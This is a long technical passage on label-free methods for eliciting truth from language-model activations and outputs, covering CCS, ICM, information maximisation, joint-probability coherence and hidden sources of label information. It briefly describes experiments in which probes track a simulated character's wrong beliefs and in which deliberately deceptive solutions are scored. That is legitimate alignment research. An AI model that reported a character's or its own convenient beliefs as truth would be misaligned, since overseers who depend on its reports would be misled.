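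Imbalance also affects methods without an explicit balance term. Canavan and colleagues trained several on sequences of computer commands, 99 or 100 percent of them safe, and tested how well they ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. None of the methods that relied on those sequences exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. On Llama 3.1 70B, a probe trained on labelled, easy number comparisons reached 0.87. With mathematical solutions, CCS and PCA did worse when every training solution was correct. When every one was incorrect, they did about as well as usual or better, which Canavan and colleagues found surprising.

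Bridle and colleagues recognised that balance and confidence do not identify the right classes. Any completely confident split into equal groups is a global maximum, whether or not the groups are natural. They illustrated this by drawing 30 points from a single round cloud and asking for ten classes. The classifier divided the cloud into ten regions with roughly equal numbers of points.

Gomes and colleagues add a penalty on complicated boundaries, which in their main example is $\lambda$ times the squared length of the weight vector. This discourages arbitrary splits, but it also favours small weights, and a probe whose weights are all zero is a hedge. A balanced split gains at most 0.69, so if $\lambda$ is large enough, the penalty exceeds the gain and the hedge becomes optimal again.

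### Hard labels and mutual predictability

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the search procedure of Wen and colleagues, excludes 0.5 by format. Every example must get a definite label, such as "True" or "False". The search looks for a set of labels $D$ with a high value of

$$U(D) = \alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I(D).$$

The sum measures *mutual predictability*. It is computed from the probability that a pretrained language model assigns to the label $y_i$ of example $x_i$, given all the other examples with their labels. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions between labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

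Here the trivial solution is to give every example the same label. Suppose the model, after seeing 99 examples labelled "True", gives "True" a probability of 0.99 for the next one. The total log probability of the 100 labels is then −1. If the model instead gives each correct, varied label a probability of 0.9, the total is −10.5, which is worse.

Wen and colleagues block this with simple constraints. If the task is to compare two responses, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" must get opposite labels. The penalty for contradictions may be too weak on its own. In the example above, with $\alpha = 50$ (their usual starting value), the uniform labels gain about 480 points in predictability, but the formula subtracts only 100 if the 100 examples form 50 contradictory pairs. They found that maximising $U$ left many contradictions, so their search repairs them directly.

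The search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if $U$ rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers $U$, though less often as the search goes on, so that it does not get stuck on early mistakes. Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

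For mathematical solutions and factual questions, the constraint is that two different answers cannot both be true. Labelling every answer "False" satisfies it. In practice, collapse to a single label was rare on factual questions even without the constraint, but it almost always happened on comparisons of responses unless the constraint was applied.

The table gives test accuracy in percent. The label column is based on benchmark labels, except for response comparisons, where it is based on labels from individual human annotators.

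| Task | ICM | Training on labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Is this answer to a factual question true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 | not reported |

ICM scored 10 to 28 percentage points higher than CCS on the three tasks where both were tested, but the comparison is uneven because ICM fine-tunes the whole model, while CCS trains only a probe. Wen and colleagues attribute most of ICM's success to mutual predictability and see the logical constraints mainly as protection against collapse.

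Wen and colleagues also found that ICM's labels worked better as prompt examples for Llama models than equally accurate labels with random errors. This suggests that ICM's errors follow the model's own understanding of the task, which is useful when that understanding is good. To test a case where it would not help, they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with mentioning the sun.

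The advantage over human labels shrank with a stronger model. In the first announcement, *Unsupervised Elicitation* (2025), an assistant trained from Claude 3.5 Haiku outperformed its human-supervised counterpart. A later assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet only matched its counterpart on average. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

Another weakness of mutual predictability is that false labels can predict one another. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.01 to two statements both being true, 0.9898 to both being false, and 0.0001 to each mixed case. Given that one is true, the other is true with probability 0.99. Labelling both "True" therefore has a mutual predictability of −0.02, almost as good as the −0.0002 for labelling both "False", even though the model assigns both being true a probability 99 times lower.

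In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) analyse an objective that avoids this. It is the probability of the whole set of labels, calculated by multiplying the probability of the first label by that of the second given the first, and so on. In the example, the log probabilities are −4.6 and −0.01. They describe ICM as a two-way variant of this objective and attribute its success to what the model learned in pretraining. That leaves open whether pretraining counts as label information.

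Canavan and colleagues ran harder tests on a method related to ICM that needs less compute and repeatedly relabels examples using the model's previous labels as a guide. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when the researchers added a character who agreed with one of two mathematical solutions at random. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. The relabelling method did better than the others on one task, where the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. The probes and ensembles tracked toxicity at least about as closely as sexual explicitness, but relabelling did not. Relabelling had no such advantage on the political statements described earlier.

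### The cost to honest uncertainty

Every term that rewards decisiveness on individual questions penalises a correct answer of 0.5. For a fair coin, the entropy term adds 0.69 to the loss if the model answers 0.5 and nothing if it is certain of heads. Information maximisation also scores a set of coin tosses higher if half get a confident "heads" and half a confident "tails" than if all get 0.5. ICM cannot express 0.5 because it must choose one of two labels. If the other examples give no clue to the coin's outcome, both labels have a log probability of −0.69, so the search picks one more or less arbitrarily and the model then trains on it.

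One reply is to use only questions with clear answers, which suits arithmetic or settled facts. For difficult research questions, someone has to decide which ones the model can answer, and the methods do not reliably make that distinction. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematical solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, and measured how much of the variance in the scores came from the mathematics. A share of 50 percent would mean the scores were equally spread on both. Some methods ranked the mathematical solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but the share was below 60 percent for every method without labels on the target task, so these methods gave nearly as confident scores to the value judgements as to the mathematics.

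The mixture was artificial, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge, and some methods separated the two kinds of text by their source. The result is still a reason not to rely on a decisiveness term to leave unanswerable questions near 0.5.

Another option is to penalise the average uncertainty across questions, but only above a threshold. Without the threshold, making any single answer more extreme would still lower the penalty. One could, for example, average $p(1-p)$ over all questions and penalise only the amount above 0.05. Nine answers of 0.99 and one of 0.5 average 0.034 and incur no penalty, whereas answering 0.5 throughout averages 0.25 and is penalised. This leaves room for some justified uncertainty, but choosing the threshold requires guessing how many questions are uncertain. The penalty also doesn't depend on which answers are uncertain, so a probe that gave 0.99 for the coin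 and 0.5 for whether cats are mammals would get the same penalty as one that gave the reverse.

In a LessWrong discussion of the method of Wen and colleagues, one commenter suggested giving higher rewards to more confident predictions, but noted that this presumes well-calibrated probabilities. Calibrating them afterwards would take at least a few correct labels. Another commenter replied that calibration mattered much less than avoiding a reward model that strongly prefers very bad outputs to very good ones. That is reasonable when only the ranking of outputs matters, but it does not help someone who needs the probabilities themselves, for instance to decide which answers a human should check.

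### Choosing a term

The choice depends partly on the form of the data. For several logically related statements, the entropy term is the natural extension of CCS, and it is safer than rewarding distance from the hedge. For contrast pairs, DRC is a better starting point than the confidence loss because it gives the same answer every time and its eigenvalues can reveal a muddled dataset. Information maximisation makes sense only if the classes are about equally common or someone knows their proportions. ICM did much better than CCS where both were tested, so it is worth trying if one can fine-tune the model and has reason to think the model already represents the concept.

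Whatever the term, it is worth calculating its value before training for a few uninformative patterns of answers, including the uniform hedge, the best constant, "yes" to everything, and a random confident split in plausible proportions. If one of these scores as well as the correct answers would, something other than the objective has to exclude it, such as the design of the probe or the constraints on the labels.

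| Term | Objective | Excludes | Trivial solution that remains | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | Minimise min(a, b)² | 0.5 for both versions | "Yes" to everything | Clear answers; truth is prominent |
| Maximum entropy | Minimise the largest H(π) that fits the answers | The uniform hedge | The same possible world every time | Clear answers |
| Distance from the hedge | Maximise the distance from the uniform hedge | The uniform hedge | The world farthest from the hedge, every time | Clear answers; worlds equally far from the hedge |
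| Noise with KL divergence | Minimise incoherence alone, about S²p(1−p)/2 | Uncertain answers, if the noise is fixed | A probe of zero length | Noise that does not shrink with the weights |
| DRC | Minimise Σ s⁺s⁻ at length 1 | Hedges and most near-hedges | Any prominent feature that differs within pairs | Truth is the most prominent such feature |
| RRC | Minimise the variance of sums relative to the variance of positions | Near-hedges on the same side of zero | Almost any labelling, if data are few | More activations than dimensions |
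| VINC-S without labels | Maximise spread, paraphrase invariance and opposition | Hedges and features of wording | Any prominent feature of meaning | Paraphrases preserve truth; truth is prominent |
| Information maximisation | Maximise H(mean p) − mean H(p) | Every constant answer | Any confident even split | Balanced classes, or known proportions |
| ICM | Maximise α × predictability − contradictions | 0.5, by format | One label for everything, unless constraints forbid it | The model already understands the concept |

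## Whether a term without labels can favour true answers

A decisiveness term can exclude hedging without labels. Under the CCS loss, always answering 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25, while confident, opposite outputs give a loss near zero. Whether the answers that replace the hedge score better depends on their accuracy. A method that answers only 0 or 1 has a Brier score equal to its share of wrong answers, so it must be right more than 75 percent of the time to beat the hedge's 0.25. CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy in the original experiments, which with complete certainty would give a Brier score of 0.29, worse than hedging.

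### Reversing an answer leaves the loss unchanged

Farquhar and colleagues prove two theorems about which answers the CCS loss allows. The first applies to any rule that assigns each question a "yes" or a "no", whether the rule follows the correct answers, common misconceptions or coin tosses. Suppose a probe outputs 1 and 0 for a pair when the rule gives "yes", and 0 and 1 when it gives "no". Each pair sums to 1, so the consistency loss is zero, and contains a 0, so the confidence loss is also zero. The probe's averaged answers match the rule exactly.

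A real probe cannot output exactly 0 or 1, because the sigmoid only approaches those values. The second theorem therefore starts from any probe and any rule. Wherever the probe's answer disagrees with the rule, the construction replaces its outputs $a$ and $b$ with $1-a$ and $1-b$. The consistency loss stays the same because it squares $a + b - 1$, and the replacement only flips the sign of that sum. The symmetric confidence loss also stays the same, because it depends on the smallest of $a$, $b$, $1-a$ and $1-b$, and the replacement only reorders them. But the averaged answer, $\frac{1}{2}(a + 1 - b)$, becomes one minus its old value, which swaps "yes" and "no".

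For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give an averaged answer of 0.85 and a symmetric loss of 0.02. Subtracting each output from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the averaged answer to 0.15 and leaves the symmetric loss unchanged. The original loss would fall from 0.05 to 0.02 under this replacement, but it still can't favour true answers, because swapping the outputs to 0.2 and 0.9 also reverses the answer and changes neither loss. Only pairs with equal outputs can't be reversed, and they give no answer.

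The answer to each question can be reversed independently of the others, so ten questions have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sets of decisive answers with the same loss. One set is entirely correct, one is entirely wrong, and the average set has five correct answers. Only 56 sets have eight or more. Choosing a set by the loss alone would be no better than guessing, and fully confident guesses have an expected Brier score of 0.5, twice that of the hedge.

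### Which answers a linear probe can learn

The theorems prove that such probes exist as functions from questions to numbers. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a linear probe may still be unable to express them, and that training may not find them. A linear probe applies the same weights to every question, so its outputs for different questions cannot always vary independently.

The number of answer sets a probe can produce depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose a probe answers ten contrast pairs by taking the difference between each pair's two activations and checking which side of a flat boundary through the origin it falls on. Barring coincidental alignments, such a boundary can produce 20 of the 1,024 possible answer sets in two dimensions, 512 in five and all of them in ten.

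Activations usually have far more dimensions than there are examples, as with the 600 contrast pairs and 4,096 dimensions discussed earlier. Normalisation prevents a linear probe from answering "yes" to every question or "no" to every question. Unless the activations have linear dependencies beyond those normalisation creates, the probe can produce any other labelling with a loss arbitrarily close to zero. For 600 pairs, there are about $4 \times 10^{180}$ such labellings.

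Nearly all solutions to the CCS loss would be useless on new questions. Burns and colleagues found that trained CCS probes do much better on questions outside the training set. Something other than the loss must therefore determine which solution training finds. Farquhar and colleagues call it inductive bias, and note that it could depend on the prompt, the optimisation algorithm or the language model. They know of no robust argument that any of these favours truth. The earlier calculation for small weights suggests that training favours whatever differs most between the two versions of a question.

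Using more examples than dimensions would rule out most arbitrary labellings, but not a feature that the language model represents along some direction, such as sentiment or somebody's opinion. A linear probe can read such a feature however many examples there are.

### What more logic adds

CCS uses only the relation between a statement and its negation, which treats true and false alike. Other logical relations do not. For example, if a method checks P, Q and "P and Q" each only against its own negation, all eight decisive assignments of true and false are equally good, but only four of them follow the rules for "and".

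| Answers to P, Q, "P and Q" | All three reversed | Is the reversal coherent? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | Yes |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | No, "P and Q" is true but P is false |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | No, "P and Q" is true but Q is false |
| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | Yes |

Reversing every answer turns "and" into "or". For example, the answers (1, 0, 0) to P, Q and "P and Q" become (0, 1, 1), which are incoherent but would be coherent if the third statement were "P or Q". Incoherence can therefore reveal a probe that reverses true and false, but only when P and Q have different answers.

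The CCS loss does not determine which of a probe's two groups of statements is the true one. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues propose using conjunctions to find out. If P and Q are statements from different groups, exactly one of them should be true, so "P and Q" must be false and "P or Q" must be true. Whichever group contains "P and Q" is therefore the false one. This requires no labels, as long as the language model can evaluate conjunctions. Burns and colleagues describe the method as possible in principle and did not use it in their main evaluation.

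The argument is sound, but it has to be applied to many pairs. Suppose P and Q are both true and the probe has put Q in the wrong group. Their conjunction is true, so if the probe classifies it correctly, the test will identify the true group as false. A majority vote over the pairs would reduce this risk. The probe must also work on conjunctions, which may look quite different from the sentences it was trained on.

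Even when it works, the proposal only determines which of the two groups to label true across the whole dataset. If the groups match the truth on seven questions out of ten, choosing the right labels gives seven correct answers instead of three, but it doesn't identify the three that are still wrong.

Conjunctions can also test whether the groups are related to truth. If a probe sorts statements by a random word in the prompt, we have no reason to expect its answers to obey the rules for "and". But a person's beliefs may obey them even if some are false. Someone who believes P and rejects Q should also reject "P and Q", even if P is false and Q is true. Farquhar and colleagues expect extra consistency rules to exclude the most trivial features but not the beliefs of a character the model is simulating.

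Adding logical combinations of the questions does not remove this limit. For ten unrelated yes-or-no questions, one could add every conjunction, disjunction and longer combination. The added questions would constrain one another, but they would exclude none of the 1,024 possible sets of answers to the original ten, because each set determines coherent answers to all the combinations.

The answers that are both coherent and fully decisive are exactly the possible worlds. Coherent answers are a weighted average of worlds, so a statement gets probability 1 only if it is true in every world with any weight, and 0 only if it is false in every such world. If every statement gets 0 or 1, the worlds with weight agree about everything, so there is only one of them. Geometrically, the possible worlds are the corners of the set of coherent answers. The uniform hedge is the average of these corners,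 and a decisiveness term moves the best answers out to them. Every corner satisfies the rules of logic, so logic alone can't be used to identify the actual world. Scoring one corner above another would require an assumption about the facts.

Having fewer corners helps in one respect. If exactly one of ten options is correct, there are ten possible worlds instead of 1,024. Choosing one at random finds the right option only one time in ten, but any two of these worlds disagree on just two of the ten statements, so the random choice gets 82 percent of the statements right on average. This accuracy looks respectable but requires no knowledge. The random choice has a worse Brier score than the uniform hedge, averaging 0.18 per statement, compared with 0.09 for assigning 0.1 to each option.

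Mathematics is the exception, because an objective that checked a whole proof would favour the truth without labels, but it would have to include the proof.

### Planted words and opinions

Outside mathematics, whether a label-free method finds the truth depends on what else the data contain. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding irrelevant features to prompts. Their main experiments used film reviews and activations from layer 30 of Chinchilla's 80 layers. They trained each kind of probe from 50 random seeds and compared CCS with PCA and k-means, which groups the differences within pairs into two clusters.

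In the first experiment, each prompt ended with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. With ordinary prompts, PCA, k-means and CCS all classified the reviews well. With the added words, their accuracy fell to 50 percent, no better than chance. PCA and k-means separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts instead. Many of the CCS probes did so perfectly while others did not, although the probes differed only in their starting weights.

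The word was the same in both versions of each question, but it could still mislead the probes through the combined feature described earlier, which here depends on whether exactly one of "positive" and "Banana" is present.

A linear probe could still recover the sentiment from the model's activations, but something else was more prominent in them. Farquhar and colleagues report that probes trained with labels worked well in all their experiments. When *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* repeated this experiment on Mistral-7B, a labelled probe had 94 percent accuracy, compared with 53 percent for CCS.

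The second experiment was less artificial. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, gave the review, and then stated a randomly chosen opinion, positive or negative, as Alice's. The unsupervised methods again mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The CCS results varied less from seed to seed than in the first experiment.

Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have detected whether two words match, which is a simpler explanation than a representation of what Alice believes. Each version of the question ends with "positive" or "negative", and so does the sentence about Alice, so a probe that detects a match will predict Alice's stated opinion perfectly. The method is unreliable under either explanation, but the simpler one makes the result weaker evidence that probes pick up other people's beliefs instead of truth.

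A third experiment was meant to remove the verbal clue. In examples at the start of the prompt, Alice identified the topics of short texts correctly unless the topic was a company, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. The prompt did not give Alice's answer to the final question. Almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for company texts while classifying the other texts well. PCA and k-means remained accurate on the company texts.

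This result is the most relevant to simulated beliefs and also the least well established. Farquhar and colleagues did not find it with T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, which remained accurate on both kinds of text. *Cluster-norm* reports that it did not reproduce on three other models.

T5-FLAN-XXL was also more resistant to the explicit distractions. One mention of Alice's opinion was not enough to show the effect clearly, so the prompts included five. Random words did not always mislead the methods with Chinchilla either. When the task was to classify texts by topic, PCA and k-means still found the correct answers because these were more prominent than "Banana" and "Shed". The experiments therefore show that label-free methods can follow an irrelevant feature, but not how often this happens with ordinary prompts.

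Farquhar and colleagues also ran a test without a planted feature. They tried three reasonable prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On Chinchilla, accuracy improved when the prompt asked for literal, carefully researched answers, whether or not it also mentioned a fictional professor. They argue that such instructions should not affect a method that detects knowledge. This may be too strict, since the instructions could change how the language model processes the question. But someone without labels would not know which prompt to choose.

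Normalising by cluster also works without labels, and it made the probes much more accurate in the first two kinds of test. It groups prompts by the average of their two activations to remove features that both versions of a prompt share, along with the combinations these features produce. The averaging is designed to preserve truth, which differs between the two versions. But a simulated person's belief in the answer differs in the same way, and *Cluster-norm* acknowledges that the method does not distinguish simulated knowledge from other knowledge.

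### How many features resemble truth

Burns and colleagues can accept that the loss has countless solutions and still defend their method. They argue that truth has consistency properties that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". Most of the arbitrary labellings in the theorems are not features of the model. If only a handful of the model's features behave like truth, a researcher could find them one by one and then work out which is the right one.

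Collin Burns argues that a language model might represent both whether a statement is true and whether a person would consider it true. But it would rarely be useful for the model to track what one particular celebrity would think of every statement, unless the prompt mentioned that person. One could search for one feature that satisfies the consistency rules, then another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on.

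A short list of candidate features would greatly reduce the outside information needed. Choosing among all labellings of 600 unrelated questions takes 600 yes-no answers, while choosing among eight candidate features can take as few as three, if each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates. The method would then need some labels, but far fewer than ordinary training.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that only a few features would satisfy the same consistency rules as the truth. Language models can represent a very large number of features, and the beliefs of other people help predict text from the internet. A model could have separate features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, and for superstitions, and each could satisfy those rules.

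Neither side has counted these features. Roger found more than 20 perpendicular CCS directions, but this does not clearly support Farquhar and colleagues, because the probes had similar accuracy and could be many readings of one feature. In the experiments with Alice, the prompt always either contained her opinion or described how she answers, which is when Burns would expect a model to represent her opinion. The experiments do not show that models keep track of many people's beliefs when nothing in the prompt calls for it.

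Even a short list of candidates could include both what is true and what a well-informed person would say. These agree on almost every question that people can answer reliably, so labels for those questions would rule out superstition and partisan opinion but would not separate the truth from the well-informed person's answers. The two differ mainly on questions that people get wrong or cannot answer, and those questions have no trustworthy labels.

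### A theory based on the model's own probabilities

The CCS loss cannot distinguish an answer from its reverse, but a pretrained language model usually can. Suppose a model independently gives the correct answer to each of ten yes-or-no questions a probability of 0.8. The fully correct set of answers then has a joint probability of $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.107. The fully reversed set has a joint probability of $0.2^{10}$, which is about a million times smaller. An objective that rewards joint probability therefore does not treat the 1,024 possible sets equally.

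Qiu and colleagues build their theory on the logarithm of the joint probability, which they call "coherence". This is different from obeying the rules of probability. Two opposite sets of answers can both be logically consistent, and the model may still assign one a much higher probability.

Joint probability can also correct answers that look best individually. In one of their examples, a person chooses sauces for burgers and fries. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3. Otherwise, the burger gets mustard or something else and the fries get ketchup or something else, and each of these four combinations has a probability of 0.175. Mustard is therefore more likely than mayonnaise on the burger (0.35 against 0.3), and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on the fries. But mustard with ketchup is less likely than mayonnaise on both. Similarly, a false answer might be more probable on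 its own but fit badly with the answers to related questions.

The theory does not start from a setting without labels. It assumes $N$ labelled questions, drawn at random, and an unlimited supply of unlabelled ones. For each complete set of answers $A$, it subtracts a penalty from the accuracy on the labelled questions:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log_2(1/P(A)) + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Here $P(A)$ is the joint probability that the model, or *prior*, assigns to the answers, and $\log_2(1/P(A))$ is the number of bits needed to describe them using that prior. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every set of answers has an accuracy over all the questions at least as high as its score. The correct answers have perfect accuracy on the labelled questions, so their score is 1 minus their penalty. The highest-scoring set scores at least as high, so when the bound holds, it is at least that accurate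 over all the questions.

A calculation shows how much this guarantees. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-no questions, the prior treats them as independent, and $\delta$ is 0.05.

| Prior's probability for each correct answer | Bits for all the correct answers | Guaranteed accuracy with 100 labels | With 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 14.5 | 58% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 152 | none | 61% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | none | none |

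A good prior reduces the number of labels needed, but the guarantee is weak unless the prior gives the correct answers very high probability. Real accuracy could be much better than the guarantee. Without labels, $N$ is zero and the formula gives no guarantee.

The main theorem concerns which prior to use. Let $Q$ be any distribution over complete sets of answers, $H(Q)$ its entropy, and $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ the KL divergence that measures how poorly the prior $P$ approximates it. Write $L$ for $\log_2(1/\delta)$. With probability $1-\delta$, the accuracy of the highest-scoring set is at least

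$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{accuracy}] - \sqrt{2L/N} + \bigl(H(Q) - \text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\bigr)\sqrt{(2+o(1))/(NL)}.$$

Only the KL divergence depends on the prior. If $Q$ is the distribution that generates the correct answers, the bound is highest when the prior is as close to $Q$ as possible. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the closest approximation anyone can obtain, since it has learned from the largest sample. This argument is a practical judgement and not part of the proof.

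The theorem also assumes that $L$ is much larger than the number of bits needed to describe the answers. For the table's 152-bit row, $\delta$ would have to be far below $2^{-152}$ (about $2 \times 10^{-46}$). The result therefore concerns extremely unlikely failures, not typical performance. Qiu and colleagues call this a strong assumption. They add that the method with the best lower bound need not be the best method, and they did not compare theirs directly with other forms of regularisation.

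Methods such as ICM have no term for accuracy on labelled questions. To cover these methods, Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising joint probability alone is equivalent to the labelled objective if the prior has already learned from the labelled examples and the number of unlabelled questions is right. They give a heuristic argument for this, but no proof.

They also consider whether the method might settle on answers that fit together but are false, such as a conspiracy theory. To avoid this, they require the correct set of answers to have a higher log probability than the average set drawn from the prior. The correct set need not contain the most probable answer to every question.

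The correct answers can meet this condition without being the best-scoring ones. Suppose the model again answers ten independent questions, giving its preferred answer a probability of 0.8 each time. A set of answers drawn from the model has an average log probability of −7.2 bits. If the model prefers the wrong answer on one question, the correct set has −5.2 bits and meets the condition. But the most probable set, which contains the mistake, scores higher, at −3.2 bits. With two mistakes the correct set only equals the average, and with three it falls below it. In this example, the condition amounts to requiring that the model not be overconfident. For the correct set to score best, the connections between the questions would have to be strong enough to outweigh each mistake.

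In experiments, a term without labels sometimes favoured true answers and sometimes did not. Qiu and colleagues had a Llama model with a billion parameters repeatedly resample its answers to school mathematics problems, each time using some of its other answers as examples. Averaged over 100 runs, accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent, and on separate test questions it rose from roughly 30 to 40 percent. Early trials were unstable, and some collapsed into a narrow range of poor answers. To reduce this, the researchers drew half the new answers from the model's original distribution.

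Another experiment compared honest mathematical solutions by GPT-5 with deliberately misleading ones, using a model with only 0.6 billion parameters as the prior. The misleading solutions had higher probabilities when judged one at a time, but the honest ones gained more probability when considered alongside solutions to related problems. This is encouraging, but the misleading solutions were written under explicit instructions to deceive, and it is unclear whether naturally occurring errors would show the same pattern.

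In a third experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku resampled its answers to 12 scientific and four emotional questions over 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, and the model eventually called photosynthesis a "sacred invitation". The answers had become more alike, and so easier to predict from one another, but no more informative about photosynthesis. Qiu and colleagues chose this example partly because it was striking, and two other set-ups gave less consistent results.

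### Whether pretraining supplies label information

Pretraining on human text supplies label information because it makes a language model's probabilities depend on which answers are correct. If whales were fish, biology textbooks would describe them as fish, and a model trained on those textbooks would give a lower probability to "Whales are mammals". Qiu and colleagues agree in substance, describing the search for probable answers as unsupervised but the whole process, including pretraining, as semi-supervised.

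These methods are still useful, because nobody has to label the new questions and one pretrained model can serve for many tasks. But when joint probability picks out the true answers, it does so because the prior already favoured them, either directly or through their connections to other answers. The same objective would favour false answers if the prior came from text by people who consistently believed them.

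CCS also benefits from pretraining, since the activations come from a pretrained model. But while joint probability uses the model's preference for one answer over another, the CCS loss uses only the arrangement of the activations, and pretraining may or may not have made truth prominent in that arrangement.

Burns and colleagues deliberately avoided the model's output probabilities, which lean towards what people write, because models learn to imitate human mistakes. Using activations avoids relying directly on what the model would write, but it gives up the asymmetry between true and false that the outputs provide, and the resulting signal may have nothing to do with truth.

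Human text is a good source of label information when many people know the answer and write it down, but a poor one when they share a misconception. If nobody has answered a question, the text can help only by providing related facts from which the model infers an answer. If that inference is wrong but fits well with the model's other answers, joint probability will not reveal the mistake.

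## How to find label information in a method called unsupervised

Pretraining on human text gives a language model label information that no later step can remove. Researchers can add more when they build a dataset, choose settings or score the results, even if the loss contains no labels. A reader can find this added information by checking whether each step of the procedure could be carried out without the correct answers. Computing the final accuracy requires them, but this use of labels is harmless because it doesn't affect the probe's answers. A step is a problem if the probe's answers, or the choice of which ones to report, would have been different without the labels.

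There are four places to check. The sign comes first because the other checks compare accuracies, which mean little until the sign is fixed.

### 1. The sign

Because the CCS loss does not determine which of a probe's two groups means "yes", Burns and colleagues try both readings on each test set and report the higher accuracy. A probe that is right on 30 percent of the questions therefore scores 70 percent, and no probe can score below 50.

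Most of their test sets have 400 questions. Someone who answers by tossing a coin gets 200 right on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Choosing the better reading turns every shortfall into an equal surplus, so the expected number of correct answers is 200 plus the average distance from 200:

$$200 + 10\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 208.$$

Pure guessing thus scores about 52 percent instead of 50. With only ten questions it would score 62 percent.

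The correction is only two points if each guess is independent of the others. A probe applies the same weights to every question, so its accuracy can be much further from 50 percent by chance. Reversing all the weights of a linear probe reverses all its answers, and a random set of weights is as likely as its reverse. Untrained random probes must therefore average exactly 50 percent before anyone chooses the sign. In the experiments of Fry and colleagues they averaged 64 percent, so the sign choice must account for the other 14 points.

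The choice supplies one bit of label information for each test set. A real user would need to get that bit elsewhere, and could get it from the conjunction test described earlier or from a few labelled questions. If the two groups match the truth on 70 percent of questions, a majority vote over nine labelled questions picks the right sign about 90 percent of the time. If they match it on only 55 percent, even a vote over 101 labelled questions picks the right sign only about 84 percent of the time.

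A researcher can test how much a result depends on the sign, the choice of which group counts as "true", by setting it with labelled questions from outside the test set and keeping it the same for every dataset. This matters most for claims about transfer. Burns and colleagues found that probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 percent accuracy across their datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same data. But if the sign can be chosen separately for each test set, a probe whose "true" group became the "false" group on a new task would still score well.

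Farquhar and colleagues chose the sign more carefully in their experiment with a character who gives wrong answers about companies. They used only texts about other topics, then applied the same sign to the company texts. A probe that gave the character's wrong answers was therefore scored as wrong.

### 2. Class balance

Burns and colleagues also balance their datasets, so that each of the two possible answers is correct half the time. Doing this requires labels, and the normalisation step relies on it. (Exactly half the statements in a set of contrast pairs are always true. What can be unbalanced is the share of questions whose answer is "yes".)

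Suppose the answer to 90 percent of the questions is "yes", and the model has a truth feature with the value +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Among the "Yes" versions, the average value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Subtracting this average leaves +0.2 for the true statements and −1.8 for the false ones. Among the "No" versions, the average is −0.8, so subtracting it leaves +1.8 for the true statements and −0.2 for the false ones.

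So for nine questions out of ten, the two versions are at 0.2 and −0.2, which the sigmoid turns into 0.55 and 0.45. A probe that has found the exact truth feature therefore appears to hedge on most questions. Its CCS loss is 0.18, compared with 0.07 on balanced data and 0.20 for the best constant answer. Larger weights would lower the loss, but they would also lower it for a competing feature.

The table repeats the calculation for other proportions. The fourth column is the average squared distance between the two versions, which PCA maximises. The last column assumes that the probe has found the right direction but the difference between the two versions contains random noise with standard deviation 1.

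| Share of "yes" answers | "Yes" version, if true | "Yes" version, if false | Squared separation | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1 | −1 | 4 | 98% |
| 80% | +0.4 | −1.6 | 2.56 | 83% |
| 90% | +0.2 | −1.8 | 1.44 | 69% |
| 99% | +0.02 | −1.98 | 0.16 | 52% |

Imbalance therefore makes truth harder to find, because a competing feature that is evenly divided keeps its full separation. When 90 percent of answers are "yes", such a feature only needs to be 60 percent as strong as truth to overtake it in PCA. Imbalance also puts the threshold in the wrong place, so noise turns many correct "yes" answers into "no".

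AUROC can help distinguish a wrong threshold from a worse direction. Normalisation shifts the difference between versions by the same amount for every question, so it doesn't change how a given direction ranks the questions. In the noisy example, the AUROC is 0.998 in every row. If accuracy falls but AUROC does not, the threshold is wrong, whereas if both fall, training has probably found a worse direction.

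Angsten and Hays (2023), in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, tested this on some of the original models and datasets. They created the imbalance by discarding questions with one of the two answers. On IMDB film reviews, accuracy and AUROC fell considerably once the split reached 20/80. On the inference dataset RTE, the decline was milder and became considerable at 10/90. The fall in AUROC suggests that the search itself got worse. Angsten and Hays were also surprised by how well CCS withstood imbalance on some datasets, so a moderate imbalance need not make the method fail.

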